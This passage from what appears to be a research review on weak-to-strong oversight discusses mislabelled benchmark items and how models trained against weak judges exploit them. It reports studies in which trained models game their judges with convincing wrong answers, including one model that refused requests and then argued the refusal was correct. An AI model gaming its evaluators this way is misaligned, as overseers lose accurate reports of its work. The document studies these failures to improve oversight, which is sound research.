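Here π is the share of wrong labels in the whole set, *c* is the share of wrongly labelled items that the selection keeps, *f* is the share of all items that it keeps, and θ is the share of wrong labels among the kept items. When the selection kept only images on which all 66 classifiers failed, it kept about 21% of the wrongly labelled images and fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled ones.

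The same thing can happen with trajectories. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 attempts have the wrong label, and the experimenter keeps only those on which several good judges disagree with the label. Perhaps 32 of the 40 mislabelled attempts survive, along with 48 of the other 960. The initial error rate was only 4%, but now

θ = 0.04 × 0.8 / 0.08 = 40%.

A perfect judge would score 60% on this set, and the experimenter might take that score as proof that the work is extremely hard to check. *AgentHorizon*'s hard set could have the same problem, though the way it was built should keep the initial error rate low.

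Selection by failure doesn't always have this result. Guo also examined ImageNet-A, whose builders collected images that a classifier got wrong and then had people select the clear ones. About 10% of its labels were wrong, no more than in ImageNet as a whole. The careful human review probably helped.

In agent benchmarks, such errors often come from tests that are too strict. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 138 programming tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve. At least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions, although three experts had reviewed each task before it was included in the benchmark. OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which it later audited in *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*,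 many tests were too strict because programmers had written them to verify one specific change.

In a weak-to-strong experiment, when an overseer accepts a good repair that a test like this rejects, the experimenter records a false positive and wrongly concludes that the overseer is gullible.

### Separating hard items from mislabelled ones

The verdicts of many judges can help to find wrong labels. Stronger judges should agree with the label more often than weaker ones if the item is hard but correctly labelled, and less often if the label is wrong. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, turned this into a statistical test. For each item, they compared how well two curves fitted the answers of 114 models. The first curve represents the case where a sufficiently capable model would always agree with the label, and the second the case where it never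 would. They flagged the items for which the second curve fitted better.

About 81% of the flagged items were mislabelled or had no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the others. These figures rely on verdicts that GPT-5.4 assembled from several strong models, so an error those models share could go unnoticed.

Land and Bikel audited both of the chat testbed's out-of-distribution sources, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. They flagged about 7% of the items in RM-Bench and 10% of those in RewardBench 2. They flagged 32% in one part of RM-Bench, where each item pairs a short reply with a detailed one that contains deliberate errors. The label always favours the short reply, but the detailed reply is sometimes arguably better despite its errors. They flagged only 4% of GPQA Diamond, whose questions experts wrote and other experts validated.

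This test can also flag items whose labels are correct. If weak judges guess while strong ones fall for the same plausible mistake, their answers look the same as they would if the label were wrong. A weak-to-strong experiment needs some failures of this kind, because a very capable agent may produce work that misleads capable judges. Land and Bikel recommend that people review the flagged items. Simply deleting them might remove the most useful part of the testbed.

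The last of the five checks is a review by experts with ample time. In the billing testbed, they would see the requirements, the trajectory and the repaired program, and could run as many commands as they liked, but they would not see the label or the hidden tests. Each expert would reach a verdict alone. If the experts agree with one another but not with a label, the label is probably wrong. If they often disagree, the requirements may not settle what counts as a correct repair.

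Such reviews can change the results considerably. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an expert review of answers marked wrong on six physics benchmarks. Benchmark errors, such as incorrect reference solutions and ambiguous questions, accounted for 63% of the audited cases.

Experts should review the attempts on which the judge and the label disagree, where most of the wrong labels are likely to be, and also a random sample of the attempts on which the two agree. If the experts review only the disagreements, their corrections can only raise the judge's score, and they miss any unsuccessful attempt that both the judge and the hidden tests accepted. Cui and colleagues' annotators reviewed every attempt that the benchmark's scripts had marked as failed, which could reveal only scripts that were too strict.

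## What happens to a weak judge when the agent is trained against it?

A balanced accuracy of 65% measures how well an overseer judges an agent's current attempts. Reinforcement learning against that overseer makes the kinds of attempts it accepts more frequent, including failures it mistakes for successes, so its accuracy can fall even if the overseer doesn't change.

In the billing testbed, the overseer accepted 80% of the failures that changed the stored renewal date, but only 13% of those that didn't. Training therefore rewards failures that change the date about six times as often as other failures, and the other failures become rare. If nearly all the remaining failures change the date, the overseer accepts about 80% of failures instead of 55%. It still accepts 85% of successes, so its balanced accuracy falls to (85 + 20)/2 = 52.5%. A generation–verification gap measured before training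 can therefore change as the agent trains.

### Acceptance can rise while accuracy stays flat

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a model with 4 billion parameters answer school mathematics problems, judge its answers without seeing the correct ones, and train on its own verdicts. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded the same model for correct answers instead, its accuracy rose by 3 points and the judge did not become more lenient, so the rise in acceptance came from training on the verdicts.

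In the earlier notation, the difference between the share of attempts the judge accepts and the share that succeed is

b·(1 − p) − (1 − a)·p,

which can never exceed 1 − p. Zhou kept p low on purpose by making the model answer without reasoning. When the model could reason, it was right 76 to 88% of the time and the difference was only 9 to 13 points. A weak-to-strong experiment needs tasks at which the agent often fails, so it leaves plenty of room for exploitation.

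Adding more judges helped little. A panel of three models from different families, which had to agree unanimously, still accepted 55% of the wrong answers after training. Having the judge commit to its own answer before considering the one it was shown helped far more, cutting the share of wrong answers it accepted from 72% to 1%. A judge that works this way accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself, so b can't be higher than its own error rate, which was about 7% on school mathematics. The weak overseer in the billing testbed fails on 75% of the tasks, so this limit would be of little use there.

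### Twelve combinations of judge and model

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, set out to compare two competing accounts of how quickly and how deeply training exploits a judge. One is that this depends on the capability gap between the judge and the model in training, and the other is that it depends on the judge alone.

Wang trained two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics. At each step, the model wrote eight answers to each of eight problems, and the training method, GRPO, reinforced the answers that scored above the average for their problem. The score came from the judge's confidence that the final answer was right. The judge saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer, and replied yes or no without reasoning.

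Four judges supervised both models, three supervised only the smaller one, and one supervised only the larger, making 12 combinations with two to four runs each. The table compares the start of training with step 150 on 200 problems that the models had not trained on. AUC, measured before training, is the probability that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. The fooled fraction is 0 if the judge accepts no more wrong answers late in training than at the start, and 1 if it accepts every wrong answer.

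| Judge | Model in training | AUC | Answers accepted (%) | Answers correct (%) | Fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 68 → 100 | 33 → 9 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 78 → 99 | 61 → 43 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 57 → 91 | 33 → 25 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 69 → 90 | 61 → 59 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 47 → 58 | 33 → 33 | 0.37 |
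| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 66 → 78 | 61 → 61 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.5B | 0.762 | 60 → 91 | 33 → 11 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.5B | 0.697 | 65 → 93 | 61 → 44 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 60 → 88 | 33 → 30 | 0.67 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.5B | 0.759 | 62 → 100 | 33 → 2 | 0.99 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 59 → 94 | 33 → 21 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.5B | 0.702 | not recorded | 61 → 47 | 0.98 |

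The judges accepted more answers in every combination for which Wang recorded acceptance, but average accuracy never rose by more than 4 points at any stage. Most of the wrong answers they accepted were fluent solutions with an ordinary error. In one, three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, and the strongest judge accepted the model's total of 31 instead of 41.

Wang also repeated the training with true rewards. On 500 problems, the larger model's accuracy rose by 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so its failure to improve under the judges was due to their verdicts. The smaller model gained only 2.2 points (−1.5 to 5.9), which could be chance, so its failure to improve may have had more to do with the short training than with the judges. The short training doesn't explain its steep losses under the weakest judges, though, because with true rewards it finished at 32%, about where it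 started.

The accuracy of the training answers rose in 11 of the 12 combinations, for example from 23% to 47% for the smaller model under the 7B judge. This would have looked like progress to anyone who watched only those answers. Wang examined four cases and found that the models' random samples had mostly moved closer to the answers they already considered most likely, but the accuracy of those most likely answers barely changed.

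### Does the judge decide, or the gap?

Judges with a higher AUC had a lower fooled fraction, with a rank correlation of −0.69 (−0.94 to −0.14). Within each model family, the larger judge also had a lower fooled fraction. Across families, size predicted the fooled fraction poorly, since judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters had fractions of 0.37 (Qwen), 0.67 (Llama) and 0.85 (OLMo).

The capability-gap account draws on Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, who had models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent. They gave each side an Elo rating, as in chess, so that the overseer's chance of winning is

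1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating)/400)).

Engels and colleagues then modelled how the overseer's and opponent's ratings rise with a model's general ability. If both ratings rise at the same rate, only the difference in general ability matters. If the opponent's rating stays flat, only the overseer's ability matters. The rates varied a lot between games. In debate, judges' ratings rose with general ability while debaters' ratings barely did, which fits the rival account. In a game about hiding flaws in code, the opponent's rating rose faster than the overseer's. Engels and colleagues did not train any model against an overseer, so their results are only weak evidence about exploitation during training.

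*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a stronger Gemini model on competition-style mathematics, with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems itself, and the trained model soon overtook it. The reward kept rising, but the judge's verdicts became less accurate, and the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. Training on correct answers instead raised accuracy to 77.3%. The judge's written evaluations also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, although the judge itself never changed.

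The agent exploited the judge sooner when Kenton and colleagues prevented the judge from reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than fifty words. They think the problem is worst when the judge is weaker than the model it supervises. But handicapping the judge both lowers its quality and widens the gap, so either change could explain the result.

The remedy was to have the trained model also act as a critic that attacks each answer before the judge decides. The judge then stayed accurate for much longer, and the model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%. That peak closes 45% of the gap between the accuracy reached by training on the judge alone and the accuracy reached by training on correct answers. (Standard performance gap recovered, or PGR, would measure the gap from the weak model's performance instead.) The critic needed a word limit because, without one, the judge sided with its long criticisms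 almost every time.

Wang could test the gap account more directly by comparing combinations with different judges. The 3B Qwen judge was further ahead of the smaller model than the 7B judge was of the larger one, so the gap account predicts that the 3B judge should have taken at least as long to fool, but training fooled it 3.5 times sooner. A second comparison gave the same result.

Even so, 12 combinations were too few to show formally which account was better. The fooled fraction correlated at −0.69 with AUC and −0.30 with the gap, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.95 to 0.00. Wang's measure of the gap is also just a transformed AUC minus a constant for each trained model, and only two models were trained. The one judge that was smaller than the model it judged solved nearly as many problems (58.5% against 61%), so no combination tested a judge clearly weaker than the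 model in training, the case that weak-to-strong experiments are meant to study. For now, experimenters should report both how well the overseer discriminates and how well each model does the task.

### Judges with similar scores can train very different models

Judges that are similarly accurate before an agent is trained against them can still differ in important ways. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate gpt-oss-120b, a larger model whose scores served as the gold standard. Some judges gave a score at once and others reasoned first. A non-reasoning judge with 14 billion parameters and a reasoning judge with 4 billion agreed with the gold standard to a similar degree, scoring 87.8 and 85.9 out of 100.

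Liu and colleagues then used the judges to train chat models on open-ended requests. Chat models trained with non-reasoning judges earned nearly perfect scores from their own judge while their gold-standard scores fell. Larger non-reasoning judges only delayed this. With the reasoning judges, the gold-standard scores rose too. A third judge reasoned but had never seen the gold standard's reasoning. It had an agreement of 86.0, yet the chat models trained with it exploited it much as others had exploited the non-reasoning judges. Liu and colleagues could not have used agreement before training to predict which judge would do better.

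The high gold-standard scores were also misleading. One model learned to refuse requests and then argue that the refusal was correct, which fooled both the gold standard and GPT-4.1, the judge on a public benchmark. A strong language model is therefore a risky substitute for ground truth when the trained model may find a weakness that both judges share.

### Which mistakes does training find?

An agent can exploit a judge's error only if its behavior sometimes triggers that error. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turned this into a prediction. For each known flaw in a judge, they calculated "exposure" by multiplying how often the untrained model produces the flawed kind of answer by how often the judge accepts it.

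The experiment included 36 runs, with seven judges and 14 kinds of empty or manipulative answer. The model exploited its judge in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first flaw to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. That flaw was the one the judge accepted most often in only 6 of those runs, and the one the model produced most often in only 2. On hard problems, the model exploited a judge with a static accuracy of 97.9% in all three runs, but exploited a less accurate judge (93.3%) in only one.

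The agent exploited the judge only on hard problems. GRPO compares each answer with others to the same problem, so it reinforces an accepted answer more strongly when the judge rejects most of the others. On hard problems, an accepted exploit received about 2.6 times as much reinforcement as on easy ones. This is a problem for weak-to-strong experiments because they need hard tasks.

The method has clear limits. The flawed answers were so rare in the untrained model (19 of 174,760 responses) that Lyu and colleagues had to plant them through fine-tuning. The trained model had only 1.5 billion parameters. An audit also can't cover flaws nobody has thought of, and exposure doesn't predict what happens after the first exploit. In several runs, the model later switched to a flaw that the judge accepted more often.

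The calculation is still easy for the billing testbed. Out of 100 attempts, about 25 change the stored date, and the overseer accepts 20 of them. Another 15 fail in other ways, and the overseer accepts 2, so the changed date is clearly the error to watch first.

Overly strict judges also do damage. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". One judge rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. The model then refused to answer 98% of the new questions of this kind that it had previously answered correctly. The loss did not show up in its overall accuracy or refusal rate. But when a judge wrongly accepted an individual answer, the model mostly repeated the mistake only on that question. Experimenters should therefore measure an overseer's errors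 separately for each kind of task and failure.

### Training doesn't always exploit a flawed judge

Several studies looked for exploitation and found little or none. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes training a small coding model with tests that wrongly passed some faulty programs. The share of rewarded faulty programs stayed flat, and the model improved. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a judge trained to estimate its own certainty never gave an average reward above the model's true accuracy, and the difference between the two stayed flat throughout training.

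*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports that training with an imperfect checker can either improve or worsen the same starting model. An exact checker scored every attempt, even when an imperfect one supplied the rewards. Training on the exact score raised that score from 0.731 to 0.871 on average, and training on a language model's verdicts raised it to 0.865. With one deliberately flawed checker, the score from that checker reached 0.940 while the exact score fell to 0.667. Another flawed checker accepted everything almost immediately, so the model learned nothing in 137 of 150 training steps. The outcome depended on whether the checker over-rewarded behaviour that the model could reach, which fits Lyu and colleagues' results.

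An agent that doesn't exploit the judge in a short training run may still do so in a longer one. The chat models in Liu and colleagues' study improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps before their scores rose sharply, probably because they had found an effective way to mislead the judge. Most of Wang's runs were much shorter, at 150 to 200 steps.

### Stopping to collect fresh expert feedback

If the judge gets worse as the model changes, it can be updated, but it matters who supplies the new labels. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026), a study of image generation, repeatedly updated a judge on the judge's own verdicts. The judge's agreement with an outside panel recovered only briefly after each update, and the peaks fell from 0.50 to 0.19 over five rounds.

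Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, used an outside expert instead. They trained a model on a judge's scores, stopped when the expert's scores began to fall, collected written feedback on the model's latest work, updated the judge, and resumed training. One model wrote short stories, and another, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote plans for alignment experiments. Stronger Claude models served as the expert. Training directly on the expert's scores set the ceiling.

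A judge that was never updated recovered 8% of the possible improvement on stories and 39% on research plans, even when the expert helped choose when to stop training. Adding the expert's feedback to the judge's instructions recovered up to 35% on each task, which was no better than no updates for research plans. Fine-tuning the judge on the feedback recovered about 80% on stories with up to 20 times fewer expert evaluations than direct training, and all of the improvement on research plans with 10 times fewer. Judges fine-tuned only on the expert's numerical scores, without the written reasons, failed within 200 steps of each update.

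Ye and Benton also found exploitation hard to undo, which is a good reason to check for it early. But their method assumes an expert who can judge the work, so it addresses a shortage of expert time rather than work that no expert can evaluate. Using ground truth to update a weak overseer makes it stronger, so the experimenter should report how many correct verdicts the overseer received.

### Do these results carry over to agents?

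Most of this evidence comes from short answers, and the most controlled experiments used small models. The mechanism should also apply to agents, since training on the judge's verdicts favours accepted attempts whatever their length. How quickly it operates and how much harm it does are much less certain.

Agents have more ways to influence a judge because they produce much of the evidence it reads. *OSReward* (2026), which tests judges for computer-use agents, found that the judges mostly err by accepting unfinished tasks and rely more on the agent's text than on the screen. An agent can change its text more easily than it can finish a difficult task. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) explicitly penalizes empty repetition because an agent could otherwise satisfy its judge by only appearing to test. The Qwen team needed a monitor to discourage its coding agents from passing tests improperly, which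 shows that agents exploit real checks, although these checks were tests rather than a weak judge.

In the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), however, agents trained partly on model verdicts improved on separate benchmarks, and people who inspected the rewards found no substantial exploitation. The report suggests that even a wrongly accepted trajectory contains many correct steps worth reinforcing. This is plausible, but people inspecting rewards can miss the same convincing failures as the judge, and a matched training run using true rewards would have been better evidence.

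Training gives an agent enough verdicts to learn to exploit the judge. A typical run in *OpenWebRL* (2026), which trains web agents, calls the judge 43,200 times, whereas Wang's models produced only 9,600 answers in 150 steps. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) still lists keeping judges reliable under sustained training as an open problem.

### Measuring the overseer during training

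An experimenter should therefore measure the overseer repeatedly on the agent's current trajectories, because an unchanged overseer will judge old ones just as it did before. The experimenter should also train a second copy of the agent on ground truth, from the same starting point and with the same tasks and number of steps. This run provides the ceiling for the PGR and shows whether the training can improve the agent at all, which was doubtful for Wang's smaller model.

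A more capable agent tends to make subtler mistakes, so the overseer may accept more failures even if the agent never learned to exploit the overseer. The second run also helps to separate these effects, because the experimenter can compare the overseer's verdicts on both agents. Suppose the experimenter sets aside the 40 billing tasks for measurement, trains on similar ones, and has each agent attempt every task 20 times. The figures are invented.

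| | Attempts that succeed (%) | Successes accepted (%) | Failures accepted (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) | All attempts accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 85 | 55 | 65 | 73 |
| After training on ground truth | 80 | 85 | 62 | 61.5 | 80 |
| After training on the overseer's verdicts | 64 | 85 | 78 | 53.5 | 82 |

The overseer accepts more work from the agent trained on its verdicts than from the agent trained on ground truth, although the first succeeds on 64% of tasks and the second on 80%. It accepts 55% of the untrained agent's failures, 62% of failures after training on ground truth, and 78% after training on its verdicts. Subtler mistakes may explain the first increase, but the second suggests that the agent learned to exploit the overseer's errors. The overseer could do 25% of the tasks itself, so training on its verdicts gives a performance gap recovered (PGR)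 of (64 − 25)/(80 − 25) = 0.71. The untrained agent's PGR was already 0.64.

These measurements need to start early and include enough failures. In Wang's combinations, the fooled fraction typically passed 0.3 after 13 to 49 steps, so a first check at step 50 would have come too late. If the agent succeeds in 95% of 200 attempts, there are only 10 failures, and an estimate that the overseer accepts 70% of failures has a standard error of more than 14 percentage points.

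The experimenter should keep the results of these checks out of the training and decide in advance how long to train. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the model trained on the judge alone performed best well before training ended, but only someone with the correct answers could have known when to stop.
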